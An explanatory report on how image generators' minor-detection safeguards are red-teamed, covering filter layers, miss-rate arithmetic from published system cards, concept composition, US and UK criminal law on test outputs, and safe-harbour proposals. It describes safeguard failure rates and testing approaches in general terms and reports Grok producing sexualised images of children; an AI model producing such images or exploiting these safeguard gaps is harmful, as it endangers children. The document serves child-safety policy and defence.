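# Testing minor-detection safeguards in image generators without creating illegal material

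## What is being tested, and why the test can be a crime

An image generator is an AI system that produces pictures from a written description. Many can also alter a photograph the user uploads. Companies that run these systems generally forbid sexual images of anyone under 18. To enforce that rule, they need a minor-detection safeguard, the part of the system that judges whether a person in a request, an upload or a generated image is under 18 and blocks sexual content if so. The safeguard exists to stop child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or videos that sexually depict a person under 18. CSAM is AI-generated if a generative model made or altered it, whether or not a real child is recognisable in it.

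Engineers usually check a safeguard by red-teaming it, which means deliberately trying to make it fail so they can find and repair its weaknesses. With most forbidden content, the tester can view, count and store the failures, but a failure of this safeguard is an image that is a crime to produce in most countries. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, argues that the standard methods of AI safety assume access to data and freedom to experiment that the law rightly withholds here. It reports that developers either test with harmless substitutes or avoid this kind of testing altogether.

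The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK-based hotline that finds and assesses such material, counted 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with a little over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. These figures cover only still images. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a higher total for 2025, 8,029, because it also includes videos.

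These figures count only what analysts saw and judged to meet the legal definition. They leave out material nobody found, and they can rise because people report more or because offenders make more. They also don't show which generator produced an image, or whether that generator had a safeguard. This is a large gap, because most AI-generated abuse material currently comes from open-source models, according to Kale and colleagues. People can run these models on their own machines, beyond the reach of any company's checks. The IWF's count therefore cannot be used to measure how often a commercial service's safeguard fails.

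### The layers of a safeguard

When a user uploads a photograph of a person to a large commercial service and types an instruction to change it, the request passes through several checks that can block it.

The earliest safeguard is the prompt filter, which checks the text of a request before the system generates an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the company's published account of how it tested that product, describes a language model that checks each request against policy and refuses those that break it. This filter can judge age only from the text, and many ordinary requests don't mention age.

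The system next checks the photograph. Hash matching, which needs no judgement of age, compares a short digital fingerprint of the upload with fingerprints of known CSAM, so nobody has to view the picture. It can find only images that somebody has already identified, so OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* also describes a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), built by Thorn, that looks for CSAM not yet on any list. Neither tool is meant for a harmless holiday photograph of a twelve-year-old. To handle that, the system has to recognise that the person is a child and interpret the picture together with the instruction. The Images 2.5 card lists a combined analysis of uploads and prompts among its safeguards. Real children are at risk here. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports in the first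 half of 2026 from children who believed that someone had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025, though not all of the images involved AI.

The generating model is also a layer, because its training shapes what it can and will draw. OpenAI says it uses classifiers to prevent or reduce sexual content involving minors in its training data. If a developer removes pictures of children more broadly, a person or an automated system has to judge the age of the people in a very large number of images.

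After the model generates an image, an output classifier checks it before the user sees it. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes safety models that check output frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene. Human reviewers then handle what the automated layers flag and report CSAM to the authorities. Kale and colleagues cite trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder among the known effects of exposure, which is a reason to send reviewers as little as possible and to want automated layers that work well.

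Apart from hash matching, each of these layers has to estimate age in some way. The person in an uploaded photograph has a birth date, even if the system cannot see it, so researchers can score an age estimator, a model that predicts age from an image, against such dates. An invented person has only an apparent age, and two careful people can disagree about whether the figure looks 17 or 19 without either being wrong. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) used human raters to estimate the ages of people in its own generated images, all of which were lawful. That was a reasonable choice and probably the only one, but it means that an output classifier is measured against an average of opinions.

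Detecting minors is easier when faces are clearly visible, but in practice they often aren't. Creţu and colleagues note that age-estimation research has focused on images with clearly visible faces, whereas their own definition of a child covers depictions in paintings, digital art and pictures that show only part of a body.

### Why clean training data is not enough

If developers could make a model incapable of producing CSAM, the later layers and the tests of them would matter much less. The obvious approach is to keep CSAM out of the training data. Developers can refuse to collect from websites known to host it, match images against hash lists and run classifiers over the rest. These steps are worth taking, but they leave a problem because of how these models learn.

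Image models can combine concepts they learned separately. A model that has seen many purple objects and many bicycles can draw a purple bicycle without ever having seen one. Creţu and colleagues apply this to the US definition of CSAM, which they break into two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model that has learned both from separate lawful pictures may be able to combine them, even if its training data contained no CSAM. To prevent this, a developer has to remove at least one of the two concepts entirely, which would also remove any CSAM.

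Kale and colleagues tested the general mechanism on harmless material. They used CelebA, a public set of face photographs, to train image models on pictures of people with blonde hair and pictures of people wearing eyeglasses, but none showing both. When the training set was large enough, the models still generated blonde people in eyeglasses. Hair colour and eyeglasses are simple attributes that are easy to combine in portraits, so the experiment does not establish how readily a large model would combine the two concepts that matter. It does show that a model can generate a combination missing from its training data. Only a few authorised bodies could lawfully run the experiment on the two concepts themselves.

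Removing a whole concept from the training data is also hard. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out children, reasoning that "under 18" is a clearer category than "sexually explicit". They compared more than 20 automated ways of finding children in captioned images, and the best found 94% of the children. In a dataset with ten million pictures of children, that would leave 600,000 behind. Training on filtered data made their lawful stand-in for CSAM harder to produce, but not impossible. Filtering also made the model worse at drawing playgrounds and less able to produce young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother".

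A developer could go further and remove every picture of a person from the training data. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose makers did this and then could not get it to draw people. Few customers would want that product. Anyone who wants a generator that can draw people has to rely on the filters around the model and find out how well they work.

### What a direct measurement needs

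The usual measure is the miss rate, or false-negative rate, which is the share of cases a safeguard lets through out of all those it should block. The denominator contains only cases that should be blocked, so a tester cannot calculate the rate without first having a supply of them.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how a company obtains forbidden images for testing when the law permits it. The test covered all of OpenAI's content policies together, including those on violence and sexual content, and the card gives no separate result for minors. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and generated 3,112 pictures. An automated grader judged each one ten times and found by consensus that 685 broke the rules. OpenAI then calculated that its prompt and image filters together would have caught 658 of those and missed 27, a miss rate of 3.9%. The same 27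 are 0.9% of all 3,112 pictures, but that figure measures how often a hostile prompt leads to a forbidden picture on the screen, not how often the filters miss one.

So a direct measurement needs many attempts, a fair number of successes, and a record of those successes good enough for someone to check. The arithmetic is demanding. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, and attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

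1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

as Creţu and colleagues set out. To have a 95% chance of seeing a single success, a tester needs 29 attempts when *r* is 10%, 299 when it is 1%, and 2,995 when it is 0.1%. A single success shows that the system can fail and says very little about how often. If a filter misses one violating image out of 20, the observed miss rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to about 24%. OpenAI's 27 misses out of 685 narrow the range to roughly 3% to 6%.

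OpenAI ran into this difficulty with the product's "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request before drawing and often turns a hostile prompt into a harmless picture. The first 3,112 prompts produced too few forbidden images to measure the filters, so OpenAI reran them until it had 6,944 pictures, of which 464 broke the rules. This is a sensible use of computing time for violent images, but for sexual images of minors it would mean producing more illegal material to narrow a confidence interval. The less often a model produced such images, the longer the tester would have to keep trying.

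The published results reflect this. OpenAI's Images 2.5 card, published in September 2026, reports outcomes by category but has no row for minors. In the sexual category, 0.52% of hostile prompts to the main model produced a forbidden image that the safeguards would have let through, compared with 2.07% for the older Images 2.0. On minors, OpenAI says only that it runs "multiple evaluation stacks for higher-risk categories around minors", and it gives no method or figures.

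### Why each success may be an offence

In an invented example, a tester at a London company, with no special legal permission, makes 200 attempts to get sexual images of minors from the company's own generator. The model generates ten. The output classifier blocks eight and two appear on the tester's screen, so the classifier's miss rate is 20%.

A prosecutor might count ten offences in this test, even though an engineer would count only two failures. The output classifier can only act on a picture that already exists, so the eight blocked images were made too, and making an indecent image of a child is an offence in UK law. If the company logs the ten pictures so that somebody can check the classifier's decisions, the company or the tester may be in possession of them. If the tester sends the two missed images to a colleague to ask whether the person looks under 18, that may be showing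 or distributing them. Deleting everything immediately would end the possession, but it would not undo the making, and it would destroy the record that made the test useful.

An image can be illegal even if the child in it does not exist. UK law covers pseudo-photographs, which are images made by computer graphics or otherwise that appear to be photographs. Vicky Lankester, a lawyer at the London firm Brett Wilson, explains in an article on Mondaq that there is no meaningful legal difference between a genuine photograph, an AI image based on a real child and an image of a child who never existed. A red-teamer would also struggle to claim that the image was an accident, because producing it was the purpose of the exercise. Intentionally generating CSAM with AI is also illegal in the United States, as Kale and colleagues note.

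They also set out who is allowed to do what, mainly from a US perspective. Reporting hotlines are allowed to hold CSAM and train detection tools on it, but not to generate it. Law enforcement is allowed to do all of these things, but often lacks the money or technical skill to assess AI models. Developers are generally the best equipped to run the test, but they are not allowed to. The United Kingdom has since legislated a defence for testers whom the government authorises.

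### Three questions inside one test

Testing whether a safeguard works involves three questions: whether the model can produce the content, whether the classifier recognises it, and whether the safeguard as a whole stops it. A tester can sometimes answer one without testing the others. OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0, which again cover all forbidden content and not minors specifically, differ for each question.

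| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Model produced a forbidden image | 685 of 3,112 (22.0%) | 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) |
| Image classifier recognised it | 598 of 685 (87.3%) | 357 of 464 (76.9%) |
| Prompt and image layers together caught it | 658 of 685 (96.1%) | 406 of 464 (87.5%) |
| Forbidden image got through, as a share of all attempts | 27 of 3,112 (0.9%) | 58 of 6,944 (0.8%) |

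Thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden images, but the filters missed a larger share of them, perhaps because the model had already refused the obvious cases and left the difficult ones. The two effects nearly cancel out. Thinking mode would look more dangerous than non-thinking mode from the classifier's score alone, and much safer from the model's output alone.

The questions also differ in how much illegal material is needed to answer them. A tester can check whether a classifier recognises CSAM without running a generator, by using existing images that the tester may lawfully hold or lawful substitutes that are somewhat less realistic. It is harder to determine whether a model can produce CSAM, because a run of refusals shows only that the model did not produce it for those prompts. Creţu and colleagues observe that safety cannot be proved with current theory and that trying every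 possible input is infeasible. Researchers have begun to look for evidence of capability inside the model instead, without generating any images.

Whether the safeguard stops the content depends on the whole system, with every filter switched on and configured as it is for customers. Parents and regulators mostly want to know whether the safeguard works under these conditions, and people outside the company are in the worst position to find out. On the companion page to their paper, *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale and colleagues list outside assessment of safeguards as an open problem, partly because companies may have little incentive to give researchers the access they would need.

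## United States: red-teaming without a legal defence

Federal law gives an American AI company that tests its own generator no more protection than it gives an outsider. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that the federal government authorises only one group to handle CSAM, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that receives reports from online services. Companies and academic researchers have no exemption for testing. Not every successful test would be a crime, because the US Constitution protects some pictures of children who do not exist. But a tester cannot be sure in advance what the model will generate, and in doubtful cases a jury has to decide whether the picture was illegal.

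### The federal statutes

Federal law still uses the older term "child pornography". The main provisions are in the U.S. Code's *Sexual Exploitation and Other Abuse of Children* (2022), a chapter of Title 18, the federal criminal code. Section 2256 defines child pornography as a picture of sexually explicit conduct that meets any one of three conditions:

- its production involved a real minor engaging in that conduct;
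- it is a computer image that is, or is indistinguishable from, an image of a minor engaging in that conduct;
- someone created or altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in that conduct.

A picture is "indistinguishable" if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons and paintings. A photorealistic picture of an invented child meets the second condition.

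Section 2252A makes it a crime to knowingly transport, receive, distribute or possess such a picture, or to access it with intent to view it. Receiving or distributing one carries five to 20 years in prison. Most of these charges have a defence, which PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2252A* summarises as applying if the images used real adults or did not come from real minors. The defendant has to raise and prove this defence, and cannot use the "no real minor" version if the picture shows an identifiable minor.

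It is unclear how the defence applies to an image generator. An invented face is not copied from any one person, but the model learned to draw faces from photographs of real people, including children. Congress wrote the defence long before such models existed, and its text does not settle whether a picture "uses" a child whose photograph was in the training data.

The obscenity statute, section 1466A, covers anyone who knowingly produces, distributes, receives or possesses an obscene picture of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. Prosecutors need not prove that the minor exists. Under the test from *Miller v. California* (1973), a picture is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific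 value. For certain graphic acts, a separate part of the statute requires only that the picture lack serious value. Production and distribution both carry five to 20 years in prison.

Courts judge scientific value by looking at the work itself, taken as a whole. The scientific value of a red-team exercise lies mostly in the record of how the system behaved, which weakens a tester's argument that an image made to check a safeguard has scientific value.

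Both statutes also have a narrow defence to possession. It protects a person who had fewer than three images and promptly and in good faith either destroyed them or reported them to a law enforcement agency and gave it access. The text of section 1466A in the U.S. Code (2010) also requires that the person did not keep any image or let anyone except law enforcement see it. Section 2252, an older provision on pictures of real minors, has nearly the same wording in the copy published by TRAC, an organisation that collects data on federal enforcement. In 2000, the Justice Department described that version as covering people who promptly report the material, or destroy it without sending it to anyone else.

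This defence suits someone who comes across an illegal picture by accident. It does not cover producing or sending one, and it limits the tester to two pictures, far too few to measure a miss rate. A tester who destroyed each picture before making the next might argue that the count never reached three, but the statute does not settle whether that argument works.

Section 2258A also requires online providers to report apparent CSAM promptly once they become aware of it, though they need not search for it, as Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has explained. The duty covers apparent violations of section 2252A but not of the obscenity statute. A company whose test produced an image would therefore have to decide which law the image fell under, and whether the duty applied at all to something its own employee had made on purpose.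 If the company did report the image, the report would be evidence of what the employee had done. Section 2258B shields providers from liability for reporting and for preserving what they report, but not for making the image.

### Free Speech Coalition and Anderegg

The Constitution protects some of these pictures under *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). In 1996, Congress had extended the federal child pornography ban from pictures of real minors to any picture that "appears to be" of a minor. The Supreme Court struck down the extension because its earlier decisions had allowed such bans in order to protect the children used to make the pictures, and the extension covered pictures made without any children.

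The Court also rejected the government's other justifications, and a later appeal ruling, *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (Law.co, 2026), reviews them. The government had argued that offenders could use virtual images to groom children and that the images encourage abuse. The Court answered that the government may not ban speech fit for adults because children might see it, or because it might prompt someone to commit a crime later. The government also argued that a ban would help to close the market for real material. The Court found this implausible, since few producers would risk abusing real children if computer images would do. Finally, the government argued that real and virtual images were becoming hard to tell apart in court, but the Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

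The decision did not protect obscenity, and it did not consider altered photographs of real children, which the Court said "implicate the interests of real children". Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A, which covers obscene images whether or not the child exists. It also replaced "appears to be" in the general definition with the narrower "indistinguishable from". It remains doubtful whether the government can apply even that narrower wording to a picture of an invented child that is not obscene. For this reason, *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) concluded that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers some AI-generated CSAM but not all of it. Its examples of unprotected material include faked pornographic images of real teenage girls.

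*Anderegg* is the first of these cases in which a federal appeals court considered the question for a modern image generator and possession at home. Lee (2026) wrote the opinion in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* for the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. According to the government, Steven Anderegg, a software engineer with a background in AI models, used a generator on his own laptop to make hundreds of sexual images of children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Prosecutors charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a minor. The prosecutors conceded that the images did not depict a real child.

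On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. It relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a person for merely possessing obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Supreme Court had made an exception for pictures of real children, to protect those children and reduce the market for such pictures. The Seventh Circuit decided that the exception did not cover Anderegg's images, because *Free Speech Coalition* had already rejected every reason the government gave for extending it.

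Two of the three judges were uneasy about the result, and Lee, joined by Judge Kolar, wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance. He observed that AI images are now virtually indistinguishable from photographs, and that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major training dataset. He reasoned that the concerns behind *Osborne* might apply if demand for generated images created demand for real abuse images to train on, but the record in the case contained too little evidence to decide that.

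The ruling changes very little for a company that tests its generator. It protects possession in a home, but the production, distribution and transfer charges against Anderegg all stand. El Espectador's *Corte de EE. UU. avala guardar en casa imágenes de abuso infantil* reports Pfefferkorn's similar point that the authorities can still prosecute private users for producing the material, downloading it from another person or taking it out of the house. Red-teaming a generator means producing images, normally on company servers. An engineer who worked from home would have a better argument for possessing an image on a laptop than for producing it.

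Courts elsewhere have also upheld charges under the same statute. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), as published by CounselStack, the Eighth Circuit rejected the argument that because obscene anime images depict no real child, the government cannot punish someone for receiving them. The court cited its own 2019 decision refusing to strike down the possession provision as a whole. In June 2026, a federal jury in Springfield, Missouri, convicted a man of offences that included using an AI website to produce obscene images, according to the Justice Department.

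### One successful test, step by step

In a hypothetical example, an engineer in California tests her employer's generator, and it produces a photorealistic sexual image of a child who does not exist. She saves the file, shows it to a colleague at her desk to check the apparent age, and sends it to a contractor who labels images for the company.

| Step | Possible federal offence | What remains uncertain |
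|---|---|---|
| The model produces the image | Producing an obscene depiction of a minor (1466A) | Whether a jury would find it obscene |
| She saves the file | Possession (2252A and 1466A) | Whether "no real minor" is a defence for a model trained on photographs of real children |
| Her colleague looks at it | For the colleague, accessing it with intent to view (2252A) | Whether showing a screen also counts as distribution by the engineer |
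| She sends it to the contractor | Distribution by her and receipt by the contractor (2252A and 1466A) | Whether the image is obscene, and whether the "no real minor" defence holds |

If she had deleted the file at once, she could have tried to use the defence for fewer than three images against a possession charge. She probably lost that defence by keeping the file for the record, and certainly lost it by letting her colleague look. By the last step, she faces the serious potential charges, and the contractor could also be charged for opening a file that a client asked him to label.

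A red-teamer's sincere wish to repair the safeguard is not a defence, though it might persuade a prosecutor not to charge her or a judge to be lenient. The statutes require that a person act "knowingly", which concerns whether she was aware of what she was making or sending. Her employer could also be prosecuted, since American companies can be criminally liable for what their employees do in the course of their work.

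Her position is worse if she tests the editing function by uploading a photograph of a real child. The result would meet the third condition in the definition of child pornography, so she could not argue that no real minor was involved. Section 2252A also makes it an offence to produce altered images of an identifiable minor with intent to distribute them. The maximum sentence is 15 years in the text that CustomsMobile last checked for updates in August 2026. Using a consenting adult's childhood photograph would not avoid the problem, because the definition of an identifiable minor includes anyone whose image as a minor was used to make the picture, provided the person is recognisable.

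A prosecutor might well decline to charge any of this, but the engineer and her employer cannot know that beforehand. A company lawyer who has read the table is likely to advise against running the test.

### What people told the Stanford researchers

A main finding of a Stanford report published in May 2025 was that legal risk was hindering mainstream AI companies' efforts to red-team their models for CSAM. Pfefferkorn, Shelby Grossman and colleagues interviewed 52 people, including educators, platform staff, law enforcement officers, legislators and victims. They also analysed documents from four public school districts and classified state legislation, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Pfefferkorn's policy brief from the same study, *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, dates the interviews to between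 mid-2024 and early 2025.

Pfefferkorn wrote in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) that platforms, including some AI companies, were generally confident that they could detect AI-generated CSAM. They reported the CSAM they found to NCMEC without systematically checking whether AI had made it, which left that job to NCMEC and the police. Frontline staff believed that their platforms still had little AI-generated material. But staff see only what their tools flag and what users report, so they would not know about material that both had missed, and their confidence can't replace a measured miss rate.

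Companies have said very little publicly about their own tests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told Mithani that in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material and continue to assess what its models can do, but didn't explain how. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said his organisation would do more red-teaming itself if it could, "but we don't, because there's so much uncertainty" about which parts are legally risky. When one of Thorn's detection models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who may lawfully store and review CSAM, whereas in ordinary software work an engineer would examine the failures, make a change and rerun the test the same day.

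These accounts are good evidence that legal fear affects what people do. They agree with what Kale and colleagues reported from the developers' side, and Rust-Smith described a specific activity that his team had given up. But the 52 interviews were spread over five groups, so only a modest number were with people who build AI models, and those people were not chosen at random. The interviews cannot show how many companies skip such tests, or how much worse their safeguards are as a result. They also cannot separate fear of prosecution from other reasons not to test, such as cost, distress to staff or the embarrassment of a bad result. Interviewees at companies have some reason to mention the law first, because that explanation reflects best on their employer. The most direct check would be whether testing increased after a legal change, but the interviews ended before any such change.

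### Pfefferkorn's proposal

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. It would let AI companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. She wants it to be "tightly-scoped", in Mithani's words, and points to the REPORT Act of 2024 as a model for the drafting. That short law made companies keep the material behind their reports for a year. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote.

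Mithani describes three other, weaker routes that Pfefferkorn considers. The Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter" stating that it will not prosecute this kind of testing. The president could issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either one, as President Trump did with President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but this would not scale and would tend to favour firms that already have good lawyers in Washington.

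The comfort letter has a precedent in computer security. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Security researchers who looked for flaws in other people's systems risked prosecution under it, and some kept quiet about what they found. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging people for "good-faith security research". To qualify, testing must be done to find or fix a flaw, be designed to avoid harm, and produce results used mainly to make systems safer. The policy does not protect people who act in bad faith and call it research.

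After xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of children, Pfefferkorn pressed the comparison in a New York Times article of 12 January 2026, which Stanford HAI lists as *There's One Easy Solution To The A.I. Porn Problem*. Newser's summary quotes her call for immediate congressional hearings and her warning that "we cannot afford years of government inaction again". She was referring to earlier inaction in computer security, where the department protected researchers only after major hacks by Russian adversaries.

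The analogy holds on the main point, that a law written against offenders can also deter the people who fix the weaknesses offenders use. It is weaker on what the testing produces. A security researcher can often prove that a flaw exists without taking any data, and can then describe it in a report that is lawful to hold, but a successful CSAM test produces the illegal material itself. The owner of a computer can also authorise someone to attack it, which removes the offence, whereas nobody at an AI company can authorise an employee to make CSAM. A policy modelled on the 2022 one would therefore need additional rules on how many images a tester may make, who may see them, where they are stored and when they are destroyed.

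Another limit of measures short of legislation is that a Justice Department policy does not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs. Companies that wanted to be safe would still have to consider the law of every state where they had staff or servers.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of researchers who examined their systems in good faith and followed rules on disclosing their findings. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on that proposal, assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Such promises would help outsiders who test for bias or fraud, but they cannot do much for those who test minor-detection safeguards, because a company cannot exempt anyone from criminal law.

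### Objections to a safe harbour

Mithani raises the fear that an offender could claim to be a tester. Pfefferkorn's answer is to give immunity only to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. The facts alleged in *Anderegg* suggest why immunity has to depend on the employer's authorisation rather than the person's skills. Anderegg was a software engineer who knew AI models well, so a rule for qualified experts might have covered him, but a rule limited to work a company had assigned would not, since he allegedly worked on his own laptop and sent the results to a minor.

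An employee could still abuse an authorised project. Written test plans, access logs and a second person in the room would make that harder, and a legislature could require all three. Pfefferkorn's condition also shuts out independent researchers unless the company hires them, so a university team would need a contract with a company to check its claims. The safe harbour would then help internal testing more than the outside assessment that Kale and colleagues found missing.

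People whose likeness appears in test images have a separate complaint. If a tester alters a photograph of a real girl, the result depicts her whatever the tester's purpose, and a leak would harm her as much as an offender's image would. Congress could address this by limiting the safe harbour to images of invented people, following the distinction the Supreme Court drew in 2002. But that would exclude tests that edit uploaded photographs of real people, which is how people usually make fake images of someone they know. Testers could partly fill the gap by uploading generated faces of nobody real. This would show how the system treats a childlike face in an upload, though perhaps not how it treats an ordinary family snapshot. Even an invented face may resemble a real child, so secure storage and early deletion would still matter.

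Careless companies are a harder problem, because a safe harbour permits testing but does not require it. A company that avoids tests because it would rather not know the results will go on avoiding them. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a reply to Pfefferkorn's January article, agrees that the law limits honest testing and should change. But it doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer, and complains that the industry often hands red-teaming to contractors in developing countries.

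Even a careful company may not want to publish its results. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, an industry guide, warns that a higher number of harmful outputs may only mean that a company has tested or detected more. A company that tests thoroughly and reports honestly can therefore look worse than one that barely tests. Congress could address both problems by attaching duties to the legal protection, for example by requiring companies that use it to give a regulator their miss rates and the number of attempts behind them. Those duties would not reach a company that never applied for the protection, but a safe harbour would still mean that such a company could no longer cite the law as its reason for not testing.

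Pfefferkorn has heard the cruder objection in Washington that making red-teaming safer helps large technology companies when lawmakers would prefer to punish them. She told Mithani that this is hard to reconcile with the wish, also common in Washington, to free AI companies from regulation. The objection is a weak criticism of the proposal, because the protection would cover only a test that companies now have a legal reason to avoid, but it plausibly explains why Congress has not acted.

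### Bills in Congress and state exemptions

Recent bills in Congress on AI-generated sexual images mostly add penalties and duties. The ENFORCE Act would give people who use AI to create or distribute CSAM the same statutory penalties as other offenders. The Senate passed it in December 2025 (Senator Cornyn's office, *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM Passes Senate Unanimously*, 2025). The STOP CSAM Act would require a platform's reports to state whether an image is AI-generated, where that information is reasonably available. According to Techdirt, a platform that knowingly left it out could face a civil penalty of $50,000 to $250,000. In January 2026, the Senate also passed the DEFIANCE Act, on AI-enabled sexual exploitation, in response to the Grok images (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

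The bill that comes closest to helping developers is the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which concerns training data. Senator John Cornyn introduced it in July 2025. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary best practices for screening datasets for known CSAM. Cornyn's office says companies that follow them would get limited liability protection, so that a firm is not punished if its automated collection tools pick up illegal images by accident. Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) classes this as civil immunity and records no progress after the day of introduction. The bill would not help red-teamers, because they risk criminal liability and any illegal image they produced would come from a deliberate test.

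Two other bills would limit liability. The *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (Bill Sponsor, 2025) would give narrow immunity to certain entities that store CSAM for law enforcement agencies. The SANDBOX Act would let AI developers apply to a White House office to have regulations waived or modified while they test (Mitchell, 2025, *Senate Commerce Chair Cruz releases AI 'sandbox' bill creating safe harbor*). A power to waive regulations would not ordinarily cover the offences a red-teamer risks committing, because those are in criminal statutes that Congress passed.

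None of these bills would give a tester a defence to a criminal charge, although the United Kingdom has now done so for authorised testers. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term in early January 2027 will lapse, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

Some states have acted ahead of the federal government. Mithani names Arkansas as one that has written an exception for adversarial testing into its law on possessing CSAM. Such an exception protects a company from prosecution under that state's law, but not from a federal charge over the same file. It also may not help once an employee sends the file to a colleague in another state.

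## The Safety by Design commitments of 2024

In April 2024, most of the best-known AI companies publicly promised to test their models for this failure by signing the Safety by Design principles for generative AI, although American law gives them no defence if a test produces illegal material. Safety by Design means building protections in from the choice of training data onward, instead of adding them after something goes wrong. Thorn organised the project with All Tech Is Human, a group that promotes responsible technology. According to *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, their submission to the US standards agency NIST, their working group with AI companies began in July 2023.

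### Who signed and what they promised

Thorn (2024) names ten original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which sells an AI image-generation platform, joined in July 2024. Teleperformance, an outsourcing company, promised only to help its clients meet the principles. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models built by others, helped write the paper behind the principles but is not listed as a signatory.

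Google, OpenAI and Stability AI develop image generators. Civitai hosts models that its users upload, and Metaphysic makes video for film studios and lets nobody outside the company use its models. A promise to test image models therefore affects some of these signatories much more than others.

The primary document is Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which groups the promises by stage:

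- **Development:** keep CSAM out of training data, address the risk of training on both children and adult sexual content, stress-test models, and build in ways to show that an image came from AI.
- **Deployment:** block abusive requests and outputs, assess models before hosting them, and publish information about the child-safety steps taken.
- **Maintenance:** remove models and services built for abuse from platforms and search results, invest in research, and keep fighting CSAM on the company's own services.

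The document also contains more detailed recommendations. *Safety by Design*, the first annual progress report (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), explains that companies could commit to the principles alone or to the recommendations as well. Meta (2024) announced that it would follow the principles with the qualification "to be applied as appropriate".

### The promise to stress-test

The signatories promised "structured, scalable and consistent" stress-testing throughout development to find out whether their models can produce CSAM. Thorn and All Tech Is Human argue that offenders will probe the models even if developers do not. But the promise covers only testing "within the bounds of law".

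That phrase makes the promise depend on where a company works and how cautious its lawyers are. A US company whose lawyers forbid any test that might produce an illegal image can skip all such tests and still meet the commitment. A company with permission to test in the United Kingdom would have to do more. The wording is hard to fault, since nobody could ask companies to promise to break the law, but an outsider cannot tell from a signature alone what a company has tested.

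The detailed recommendation goes further, asking developers to test throughout development and again whenever an update makes a model measurably more capable in the relevant areas. It also asks them to change the model after each round so that the same request is less likely to produce forbidden content. For images, this last step assumes that an earlier request produced something forbidden, so a company that stays within US law can for the most part apply it only to lawful stand-ins for that content.

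Thorn and All Tech Is Human warn that even attempting to generate CSAM may break local law, and advise companies to consult a lawyer. They maintain that red-teaming is still possible within legal limits, and suggest one method in a footnote.

### What a signatory can still test

In the footnote's method, the developer tests separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content, including content showing a specific person, and whether it can produce realistic pictures of children. A model that readily does both, and is also good at combining concepts it learned separately, may be able to produce CSAM. Thorn and All Tech Is Human offer this method as one option and note that researchers still don't know exactly when models can combine concepts.

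This test is most informative when the model lacks one of the abilities, because the developer then has less reason to worry about the combination. If the model has both, the test shows that there is a risk but not how large it is. The model might have learned to refuse the combination, but the test can't detect that because it includes no prompts for the combination. It also can't measure the safeguard's miss rate.

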